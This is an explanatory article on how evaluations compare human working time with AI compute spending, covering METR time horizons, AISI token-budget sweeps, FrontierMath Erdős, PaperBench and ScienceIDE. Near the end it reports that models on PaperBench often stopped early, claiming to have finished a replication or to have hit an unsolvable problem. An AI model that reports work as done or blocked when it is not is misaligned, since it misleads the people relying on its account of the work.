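# Comparing human time with AI compute cost: equal-time and equal-dollar evaluations

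## What is compared when a person and an AI system do the same task?

An equal-time evaluation gives a person and an AI system the same number of hours for a task and compares the results. An equal-dollar evaluation gives them the same budget, which covers wages for the person and computing for the AI system. Researchers use both designs to judge how capable AI systems are relative to people, often in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a program can score the result. People and AI systems differ greatly in how much work they do per hour and per dollar, so the two designs can produce opposite rankings.

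### What an AI system spends

These systems are built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text in response to its input. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Companies charge for their models by the token, usually more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which uses more tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count input, output and reasoning tokens towards the budgets they set in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

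An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can work through a task over many steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the evaluation organisation METR, describes a simple version. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. The model typically rereads the record of earlier steps at each new step, so a long run can involve far more input than output.

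In a hypothetical example, the task is to cut a slow program's running time by 30% without changing its output. A skilled programmer needs four hours. An AI agent needs 40 steps, reading an average of 50,000 tokens and writing 1,250 per step, for a total of 2 million tokens read and 50,000 written. At hypothetical prices of $2.50 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, the run costs $5 for reading and $1 for writing, or $6 in total. It takes 20 minutes of wall-clock time, which is the time elapsed from start to finish, regardless of how much hardware is used.

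Three different times describe this run. The agent ran for 20 minutes, a third of an agent-hour. It completed four human-equivalent hours of work, because a skilled person would have needed four hours for the same result. At a wage of $150 an hour, the $6 spent on the run would have bought two minutes and 24 seconds of the programmer's time. The agent was twelve times as fast as the programmer and cost a hundredth as much, and neither ratio follows from the other. Ten copies running in parallel would still take 20 minutes of wall-clock time but would use more than three agent-hours and cost $60.

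METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and look up less. METR gives no exact running times because these vary greatly with the company serving the model and the agent's set-up.

### Difficulty, budget and price

Comparing a person with an AI system requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance, time and cost of people on the same task. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. A time from such a baseline, such as four hours, can be used to measure how hard the task is, used as a budget for both sides, or converted into a price.

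When human time measures difficulty, it serves as a label on the task and isn't compared with the agent's time. Most of the longer tasks in the study by Kwa and colleagues come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. The participants worked towards a target score and earned bonuses for success and speed, and the time they took became the task's length. This label depends on who did the work. On a handful of real problems in METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better.

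When human time is a budget, the hours are fixed in advance and the score is measured. The same study includes tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering problems on which participants had eight hours to score as high as they could. Kwa and colleagues labelled these "eight-hour tasks" and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours. The dataset's eight-hour tasks therefore include both tasks that people finished in eight hours and tasks that they stopped working on after eight hours.

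People with eight hours to spend may not succeed at half of all eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues' participants could earn pay for up to eight hours on a task, but when the researchers analyzed the human results with the method they used for models, the 50% success rate corresponded to tasks about 1.5 hours long. They consider that figure artificially low, because the payment scheme gave participants a reason to guess or to give up early and move on to a more promising task. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a task's length as the time in which a typical person will finish it.

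Multiplying hours by a wage converts human time into a price. Kwa and colleagues used $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 hours, and found that more than 80% of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth as much as the person would have. The calculation leaves out failed runs. METR made a similar conversion in a 2026 study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors implied about 16 hours of labour for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

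Hours of difficulty and hours of pay add up differently. An employer would pay a thousand hours of wages for a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of an agent could share them out. The two measures also use different averages. Suppose two programmers had done the invented task, one in two hours and the other in eight. Kwa and colleagues rate difficulty by the geometric mean of successful attempts, which here is four hours (the square root of two times eight). An employer who paid both programmers would have paid for ten hours, an average of five, which is 25% more than the geometric mean. The gap is similar in METR's real data. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that using the ordinary average would lengthen the tasks by about 25%.

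### Score curves and what can be equal

A score curve shows how the score a person or an agent reaches depends on what they have spent, which a single pass or fail result does not show. In a 2026 review of capability metrics, METR writes *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) for the score a person reaches after spending *x* and *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) for the agent's score, where *x* may be time, tokens or money. Reading a curve in the other direction gives the spending needed for a chosen score. To put both curves on one chart, *x* has to mean the same thing for both, and METR considers money the more natural choice when the chart compares what each spends.

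An evaluator can set any of four quantities equal for the person and the AI system: time, money, experiment compute, or score. Experiment compute is the computing used to run tests or experiments during the task, excluding the agent's own inference. It matters most when every idea needs an expensive trial, as in the NanoGPT contest, where most of METR's agent runs spent most of their money on experiments. If the score is fixed, the evaluator compares what each side spent to reach it.

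Suppose the invented task is scored by the percentage cut in running time, and the programmer and the agent both keep working after reaching a 30% cut. Assume that the agent still spends $18 an hour, that its gains slow sharply, and that test runs of the program cost almost nothing. The programmer uses ten test runs in four hours. The agent uses many more, and after its first ten it has cut running time by only 18%.

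| Held equal | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time: 4 hours each | 30% cut, for $600 | 33% cut, for $72 |
| Money: $600 each | 30% cut, in 4 hours | 34% cut, in about 33 agent-hours |
| Experiment compute: 10 test runs each | 30% cut | 18% cut |
| Score: a 30% cut | 4 hours and $600 | 20 minutes and $6 |

The agent does better in three rows and worse in one. Equal time also means very unequal spending, since the programmer's four hours cost more than eight times as much as the agent's. If the programmer instead works for 16 hours, at a cost of $2,400, and reaches a 45% cut while the agent stays at 34%, the programmer wins at both equal time and equal money. For any target above 34%, there is then no agent cost to compare, because the agent never reaches the target.

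METR draws the agent's curve as rising early and then flattening, and thinks this describes most tasks today, though it adds that the pattern could change. It uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which such curves cross. A curve can also change when participants know their budget in advance, because someone with a week to work will start differently from someone with a day. A score recorded one hour into an eight-hour attempt may therefore understate what the same person would have done knowing they had only one hour.

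### The time horizon

The best-known measure that relates agents to human time is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To compute it, Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each of 170 tasks, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted this curve:

*p* = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds, *t* is the task's length in human time, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit gives each agent a time horizon, *h*, and a value of β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success.

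With natural logarithms and β set to 1, the formula reduces to *h*/(*h* + *t*). An agent with a two-hour horizon then has a one-in-three chance on a four-hour task and an 80% chance on a half-hour task, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. The real agents in the study showed a similar drop, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

METR describes the result as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate, not the time for which the agent can work alone. "Serial" excludes work that splits into independent pieces. An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR examined this for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90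 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The estimates are also imprecise. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a later analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its tracking page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Horizons vary even more with subject matter, and were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than on software tasks.

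For comparing spending, the more important gap is that the definition sets no limit on how long the agent may run or how much it may cost. Human time enters the formula only as *t*, the difficulty of the task. On the score curve, the evaluator picks a target score, finds how long a person needs to reach it, and then checks whether the agent reaches it at some level of spending, which METR notes need not equal the human's. Kwa and colleagues set token limits high enough for success rates to level off. This choice matters because McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets raise scores substantially on several benchmarks. Within those limits, an agent would get the same credit for solving the invented task whether it spent $6 or $500.

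This matters little while agents stop improving at a small fraction of the human cost, but METR acknowledges that it becomes important once an agent is still making progress at a level of spending close to the human's. An agent with a four-hour horizon may therefore be cheaper or more expensive than a person, and the horizon does not show whether the agent or the person would do better work with another day or another thousand dollars. An evaluator who wants to conclude that the AI is better than the person first has to decide what to hold equal, such as time or spending, and whether that equality justifies the conclusion.

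## How much does the result depend on the size of the budget?

An evaluator who holds spending equal still has to choose an amount. On some tasks the amount barely affects an AI system's score, and on others it determines whether the system succeeds at all. The broadest evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers gave recent models much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarizes the work for general readers, and McFadyen and colleagues give the technical details.

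### AISI's budget sweeps

McFadyen and colleagues tested three successive models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They used five benchmarks: TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro for software tasks, FrontierMath for hard mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam for expert-level questions from many fields, and HealthBench for medical conversations. They also reused AISI's earlier results on 71 short cybersecurity challenges and on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network.

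Each model attempted each task ten times. In five runs, the agent received feedback after every submission on whether its answer was correct, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the software had saved it. An agent could submit up to 999 answers per run. Token limits ranged from 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, and the earlier cybersecurity runs had limits of 50 and 100 million.

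To draw a score curve, the researchers noted how many tokens each run had used when the agent first submitted its best answer. If run *i* reached its best score *s*<sub>i</sub> after *κ*<sub>i</sub> tokens, its curve is

*S*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) = *s*<sub>i</sub> if *κ*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging these curves gives a score for every budget up to the limit, so a single 30-million-token run also shows what the agent had achieved after 1 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues then compared the score at their own limit with the score at the largest budget evaluators commonly use.

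| Benchmark | Common budget (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks look small because evaluators already give those tasks large budgets. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Most of the improvement therefore comes at budgets below the usual upper limits, and someone who tested at 1 million tokens would miss it.

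On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak. McFadyen and colleagues are less certain. They suggest that the models may lack the necessary knowledge, or that the scoring method or agent set-up may be the cause.

The plateau also depends on how the agent spends its tokens. When the researchers split the same HealthBench budget among ten separate attempts, the share of tasks with at least one satisfactory answer rose from 50% to 78%. Achieving that rate in practice would require someone to pick out the satisfactory answer. On FrontierMath, the same split raised the success rate by only three percentage points, because each attempt needs a large budget to make progress.

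The clearest evidence for using large budgets comes from cybersecurity tasks. AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its short challenges only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some of these took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

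AISI also found that agents need more tokens on tasks that take a skilled person longer, so a fixed cap cuts off attempts at long tasks while allowing full attempts at short ones. When a run hits the cap without a solution, the evaluator learns only that the agent needed more tokens than the cap allowed, if it could have solved the task at all. Statisticians call this a censored observation. The same thing happens when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive, and the researchers know only a minimum for their survival time.

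The success rate at a given budget cap is the probability that the agent would eventually solve the task, multiplied by the probability that it does so before the cap, given that it would eventually succeed. The following hypothetical agent shows how the second probability can matter more than the first.

| Task length for a person | Solved eventually | Share of solutions within 2.5 million tokens | Success rate at 2.5 million | Share of solutions within 50 million tokens | Success rate at 50 million |
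|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 95% | 86% | 100% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 50% | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 60% | 5% | 3% | 90% | 54% |

This agent has an 80% time horizon of four hours at the larger budget and little more than one hour at the smaller. At 2.5 million tokens it looks almost incapable of 16-hour tasks, although it can solve most of them with more tokens. Counting runs that hit the token limit as failures gives a lower bound on its ability. Excluding them would overstate its ability, because the remaining runs would mostly be the ones that went well.

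AISI's real estimates change by a similar factor, with the horizon growing about six or seven times when the token budget grows 20 times. On its short cybersecurity challenges, the 80% horizon of the best current models is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For another recent model, the same increase in budget raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

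The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. Newer models gain more from a large budget, so a small one understates their ability more. McFadyen and colleagues saw this on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew.

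Evaluators sometimes have a reason to cap the budget tightly. METR points to an AISI study in which success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high for researchers to calculate a time horizon. Estimating a horizon requires failures as well as successes, so the 14-hour figure is probably less certain than the two-hour one.

McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when it ran out of tokens or when the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, so not every failed run was cut off by the budget. Among unsuccessful runs with feedback, 39% on TerminalBench ended because the tokens ran out, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. A larger cap might turn some of the TerminalBench failures into successes, but it would do little to help an agent that has settled on a wrong answer with most of its budget left.

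### Ten times the money on open mathematics problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives an agent one attempt at each of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. Each attempt ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of working time, whichever comes first.

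Of the five models tested, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the problems. It solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. Every other attempt by any of the five models ran out of budget without a verified proof, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. It solved one in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384, and the other two in one of three attempts each, which cost $363 and $617. Total spending was more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for 68 attempts at $300 each. Spending about eleven times as much therefore produced two and a half times as many solutions. The other 63 problems remained unsolved, including 56 that the model attempted two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts.

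These figures don't form a score curve, because the attempts differed in budget and agent set-up, and some of the money was spent on solving the same problems again. The repeats still show how a budget cap can affect the result. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, at costs of $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. With a $100 cap, four of those attempts would have failed.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, records that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions from any source. Many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. A failure at $300 was therefore weak evidence that a problem was out of reach, although solutions found by other means don't show what GPT-6 Astra would have done with a larger budget.

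### When a larger budget lowers the score

AISI's curves can't fall as the budget grows, because AISI credits an agent with the best answer it has submitted so far. In practice, a user usually receives one final answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, results dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

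In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found that more runs finished when agents had more time. The average score of the finished runs rose for the largest of three Qwen3.5 language models but fell for the small and medium ones. The researchers built four scientific tasks in which an agent has to find and operate a specialist model from published research, and set time limits of 5, 10 or 20 minutes. They also varied how much they told each agent about the specialist model, and ran every combination of settings five times.

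The effect was clearest on a task of estimating how much the expansion of the universe has stretched the light from each of 20 galaxies (their redshift). The score was *R*², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for giving every galaxy the average value, and negative for anything worse.

| Information given to the agent | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the task | −0.429 | −0.441 | −0.713 |
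| How to load and call the specialist model | −0.605 | −0.560 | −0.380 |
| A full recipe | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.753 |

Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that an agent without enough information uses the extra time to pursue a wrong approach until it has something to submit. Extra time helped once the agent knew how to call the specialist model, but made no difference once it had a full recipe.

Part of the drop may come from scoring only finished runs. A slow run that ends in a poor answer counts towards the 20-minute average but not the 5-minute one. Wiedmann and colleagues checked for this by keeping only the settings that had finished runs under all three limits, and the score still fell from −0.44 to −0.77. The check doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because some of the five runs in a setting may finish only under the longer limit. The result shows that more time can produce worse submitted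 answers on average, but not that it made any particular run worse.

### One long run or several separate runs

Researchers can measure the effect of budget size in two ways. AISI let an agent run up to a large limit and read off its score at earlier points. Wiedmann and colleagues started a new run for each limit. METR points out that the two methods are comparable only if the agent's behaviour depends solely on what has happened so far, not on what it expects to happen later.

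An agent that knows its budget may plan around it, as people do. Its score 1 million tokens into a 30-million-token run may therefore understate what it can do with a budget of 1 million. METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and scoring rule in advance, but says it's unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

In the FrontierMath Erdős run, the agent accidentally got nearly twice its intended $300 budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Adamczewski and Bloom charged its tokens at an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. The agent had a tool that showed its remaining budget, but when it had really spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. Attempts that reached the limit actually cost between $545 and $572.

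The researchers corrected the result afterwards by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices. This removed a $405 solution and left two in the official result. The benchmark score therefore covers only the first $300 of spending in runs that continued past that point. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the agent paced itself by the wrong figure and might have behaved differently if it had been shown its true budget.

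Separate runs avoid this problem but use more tokens. Testing an agent at 1, 3, 10 and 30 million tokens takes up to 44 million tokens per task, compared with 30 million for one long run. Separate runs also produce noisier curves, because chance affects each point independently. In the study by Wiedmann and colleagues, about 54% of the variation in scores among serious attempts came from differences between repeated runs with the same settings, so a small rise or fall between two budgets may be due to chance.

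Separate runs are even harder with people, because a programmer who has spent an hour on a task can't start again with no memory of it, as an agent can. Measuring people at several announced budgets therefore requires different participants for each budget, or different tasks of similar difficulty. Recording one person's progress during a single run is much cheaper, but that person will have planned for the full period.

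### Comparing people and agents at a single budget

Whether one budget is enough depends on how steep the score curves are around it. McFadyen and colleagues measured the steepness at their own limits by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log<sub>10</sub> 2

Here *y* is the average score, and *g* is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in budget would add if the curve kept the same slope. A *g* below one point counted as weak growth. All six models were above that level on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models tested on the short cybersecurity challenges at 50 million. If an agent loses to a person at a budget where its curve is still rising, the evaluator can conclude only that the person did better at that budget, not that the agent couldn't match the person with a larger one.

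On The Last Ones, a cap of 10 million tokens would have stopped every model from completing the attack, and an evaluator might have concluded that only a human expert could complete it. But McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for runs of up to 100 million tokens on this task, while 20 hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000 at $150 an hour. Even the largest budget was less than 3% of the human cost, so a failure at any of these caps would not have shown that a person was better value.

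If the agent wins with a given amount of time or money, the person might still overtake it with more. Human results can also be censored. RE-Bench participants, for example, had to stop after eight hours, so their results don't show what they would have done with more time. Extending the conclusion to a larger budget requires evidence about how both the agent and the person would have continued.

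People and models also need the same rules for submitting answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the models' success rate by 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they weren't. Comparing a model that can resubmit with a person who submits one answer without feedback would give the model an advantage that doesn't appear in its token count.

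Evaluators who rely on published scores often can't check how much those scores depend on the budget. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit. Without those limits, a reader can't tell whether a model that scored below the human baseline had reached a plateau or had run out of tokens.

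## What does an equal-time comparison show?

An equal-time comparison shows whether the human or the AI system has the better result after the same amount of time. A time limit also restricts how much work one person can do alone, but it sets no comparable limit for an AI system. In an hour, the system may write ten thousand tokens or ten million, depending on the speed of its servers, the number of copies running and the time it spends waiting for programs to finish.

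### Where an agent's time goes

An agent's wall-clock time has three parts. The agent generates tokens, waits for tools and experiments such as a test suite or a training run, and sometimes sits idle, for instance in a queue for a busy server. If the token generation splits evenly among *k* copies, the total is roughly

*T* = *N* / (*k* · *r*) + *W* + *I*

Here *N* is the number of output tokens, *r* is the number each copy generates per second, *W* is waiting time and *I* is idle time. The formula leaves out the time a model takes to read its input and assumes that the agent writes nothing while an experiment runs.

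Suppose a task takes 3 million output tokens and each copy of the agent generates 100 per second. One copy needs 30,000 seconds, or about 8.3 hours. Ten copies need 50 minutes if the work divides perfectly. The table adds cases where some of the work must happen in sequence, or where the agent also needs six hours of experiments that can't be shortened.

| Arrangement | Generating tokens | Waiting for experiments | Total |
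|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 8 h 20 min | none | 8 h 20 min |
| Ten copies, all work divisible | 50 min | none | 50 min |
| Ten copies, a fifth of the tokens in sequence | 2 h 20 min | none | 2 h 20 min |
| One copy, with experiments | 8 h 20 min | 6 h | 14 h 20 min |
| Ten copies, with experiments | 50 min | 6 h | 6 h 50 min |

At a hypothetical $20 per million output tokens, the output costs $60 in every row, although ten copies would cost more for input because each has to read the task. With no experiments and an eight-hour limit, the single copy would run out of time and the ten copies would finish with seven hours to spare, even though the same model has to write the same amount of text in both cases.

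### Equal hours and unequal work

Giving agents equal time can leave their spending almost entirely uncontrolled. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents 45 minutes to write a new training task for another model. Every agent's average run lasted between 41 and 48 minutes, but average spending ranged from $0.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $5.77 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies charge different prices per token, so the gap doesn't mean that one agent did eleven times as much work.

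Results under a time limit also may not show how much work each model did. In *TML-bench*, Pinchuk (2026) tested ten models on four data science competitions with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds. The logs don't record how many tokens each model used, so a reader can't tell whether a winning model made better choices or wrote more in the time available. The instructions also changed with the limit, and at 1,200 seconds they steered the agent towards XGBoost, a common method for data in tables. Average scores rose with the limit, but Pinchuk acknowledges that the rise reflects both more time and different instructions.

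Running more copies of an agent helps only to the extent that the work can be divided among them. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, compared one run at the full time limit with two runs at half the limit each, using Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Sol. For the paired runs, the attempt that scored better on test cases the agent could see was submitted. The single long run was more valuable on the five tasks tested, even though both arrangements allowed the same number of agent-hours.

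An equal-time comparison could favour the short runs, however. Two half-length runs started together would finish in half the time of a full-length run, so the fair comparison would be with one half-length run. The pair would then provide a second attempt to choose from without taking any longer. Whether parallel copies look useful therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts agent-hours or elapsed hours.

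### Researchers against an agent on PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tracked the progress of people and an agent on the same long task. In this OpenAI benchmark, the task is to produce a working replication of a machine learning paper without access to the original code. The researchers worked with each paper's authors to break the paper down into small requirements, and a submission's score is the weighted share of requirements it meets.

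Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers. For comparison, the researchers ran OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, for 36 hours and scored it after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. The model led at first, but its scores mostly levelled off after the first hour, and people were ahead after 24 hours. On the three papers with full-length human attempts, the best human submissions scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

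Starace and colleagues suggest that people started slowly because they were still absorbing the paper. The agent wrote a lot of code quickly but then failed to work out how to improve it. They note that RE-Bench had already shown agents leading early and falling behind later.

The comparison was less equal than it looks on a chart of scores against hours. The human score is the best of three attempts, while the o1 score is the average of three runs. After a week, the researchers extended only the leading human attempt on each paper. Participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the human baseline doesn't measure what people can do unaided.

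Hours were also counted differently for people and agents. Participants worked part-time over as much as four weeks and recorded their hours on a timesheet, including time when their computers ran experiments unattended. Someone who left an experiment running for ten hours overnight used ten of their 48 hours, but any thinking they did between sessions did not count. For agents with a time limit, the researchers excluded time spent retrying failed requests to the model, which removed some of the idle time that a real user would experience.

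The 12-hour difference between the longest human and agent attempts probably explains little of the gap. Across all 20 papers in the benchmark, raising o1's limit from 12 to 36 hours increased its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. The choice between an average and the best of three attempts could matter more, because scores on the same paper often varied widely between runs.

The finding is also old for this field, so current agents may fall behind much later than o1 did, or not at all. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks, gains still came early and typically levelled off after about nine hours. Agents then spent much of their additional compute retrying, debugging and repeating similar experiments. But agents don't always plateau at nine hours, since GPT-6 Astra needed 15 and 16 hours for its two official solutions to open Erdős problems.

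More recent comparisons with people don't always record progress over time. *Buildrix* (2026) compared agents with engineers on eight building-engineering tasks. The agents averaged 78 points and the engineers 84, and the agents matched or beat the engineer on three tasks. The paper lists the working time each engineer reported next to the agents' average running time. These times show how long each side took to finish, but not who would have been ahead at an earlier deadline.

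### Two agents that change places

The choice of time limit can determine which system scores higher, even when both are AI systems. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 agents an hour for each of 85 scientific software tasks. The agents had to repair faulty code or write missing parts of programs that simulate oceans, plasmas and other physical systems. A task counted as solved only if the program's output agreed with a hidden scientific reference.

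| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within 10 minutes | 49.6% | 25.9% |
| Solved within an hour | 63.1% | 67.1% |
| Average time per task | 9.4 minutes | 16.8 minutes |
| Average output per task | 13,900 tokens | 85,700 tokens |
| Estimated cost per task | $3.56 | $7.90 |

Astra would have looked almost twice as capable as Fable in a ten-minute test, but Fable overtook it at about 31 minutes and was slightly ahead at one hour. Between 20 minutes and an hour, Astra gained only 2 points, while Fable gained 11.8 and Qwen3.8 Max 30.2.

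The one-hour ranking is weak evidence of a real difference. Geng and colleagues ran Fable only once on each task and warn against treating the order of the top scores as established. The ten-minute gap of nearly 24 points is much larger, but it also depends on those single runs.

Results at equal time also depend on both the model's ability and the speed of the service. Based on the averages in the table, Astra produced about 1,500 output tokens per minute and Fable about 5,100. These rates include time spent compiling code and running simulations, so they don't measure how fast either company's servers generate text. But if Anthropic served Fable faster without changing the model, Fable's curve would rise earlier and the crossover would move. Geng and colleagues give serving speed as one reason not to read much into small differences in rank.

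Counting tokens wouldn't solve the problem on its own. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote an average of 172,400 output tokens per task, twice as many as Fable, and solved 36% of the tasks. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between success and output tokens was 0.01.

Geng and colleagues took the ten-minute scores from one-hour runs, but an agent's time limit can change how it works. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested a machine learning agent with nearly identical instructions, changing only the stated time limit and the automatic reminders of how much time was left. The agent's scores at the same elapsed time varied significantly with the total time it expected to have. The paper suggests that the agent adjusts how long it explores new ideas before refining the best one.

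*OWE-Bench* changed only the time limit it gave Claude Opus 5.5 and likewise found that the model read its deadline early and paced its work to fit. It also ran tests with real short limits. At every limit up to an eighth of the full time, Astra led Fable 5.2, a later version of Fable, by 5 to 7 points. This supports the finding that Astra does better with short deadlines, but the lead is much smaller than its ten-minute lead in *ScienceIDE*. The tasks and the Fable versions also differ, so the change in method may account for only part of the difference.

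### Contests on the human clock

Some contests give people and AI systems the same time limit. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, students had two sessions of four and a half hours each. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of its models had scored 35 of 42 points within those limits, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its own.

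The 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for universities, gave each team five hours to solve 12 problems. Each human team had three members, who shared one computer. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, the best human team solved 11, and Google DeepMind's system solved 10. AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final gave competitors ten hours to find the best approximate solution to an optimisation problem. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer, finished first and OpenAI's system came second.

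These contests use new problems and strong human competitors, and a program or the organisers can often check the answers. The results are good evidence that an AI system can produce winning work within a human deadline. But the companies didn't publish how many tokens their systems generated or what the attempts cost. Google DeepMind described its Olympiad model as exploring several solutions in parallel, so in four and a half hours of wall-clock time it could have generated many times as many tokens as a single attempt would.

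A gold medal under those conditions doesn't show that one copy of the model works as quickly as one student. Dębiak's win in the longest contest also doesn't confirm that people overtake agents when they have more time, because the contests differed in their problems and scoring as well as their length.

### Agents that stop early

An agent may also leave much of its time unused. Starace and colleagues found that every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming that it had finished the replication or met a problem it couldn't solve. They then built a version of the agent that couldn't end the task and instructed it to take one small step at a time.

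| Model | Could stop early | Had to continue |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

Both versions had the same 12-hour limit, but the change reversed the ranking of o1 and Claude. It isn't clear how much of the effect came from the extra working time, because the instructions changed too. Starace and colleagues think the new instructions suited OpenAI's models better than Claude.

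Newer models show the same behaviour on longer projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the main question of each of two AI research papers that weren't yet public. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for experiments. The papers' original authors reviewed the agent's two submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

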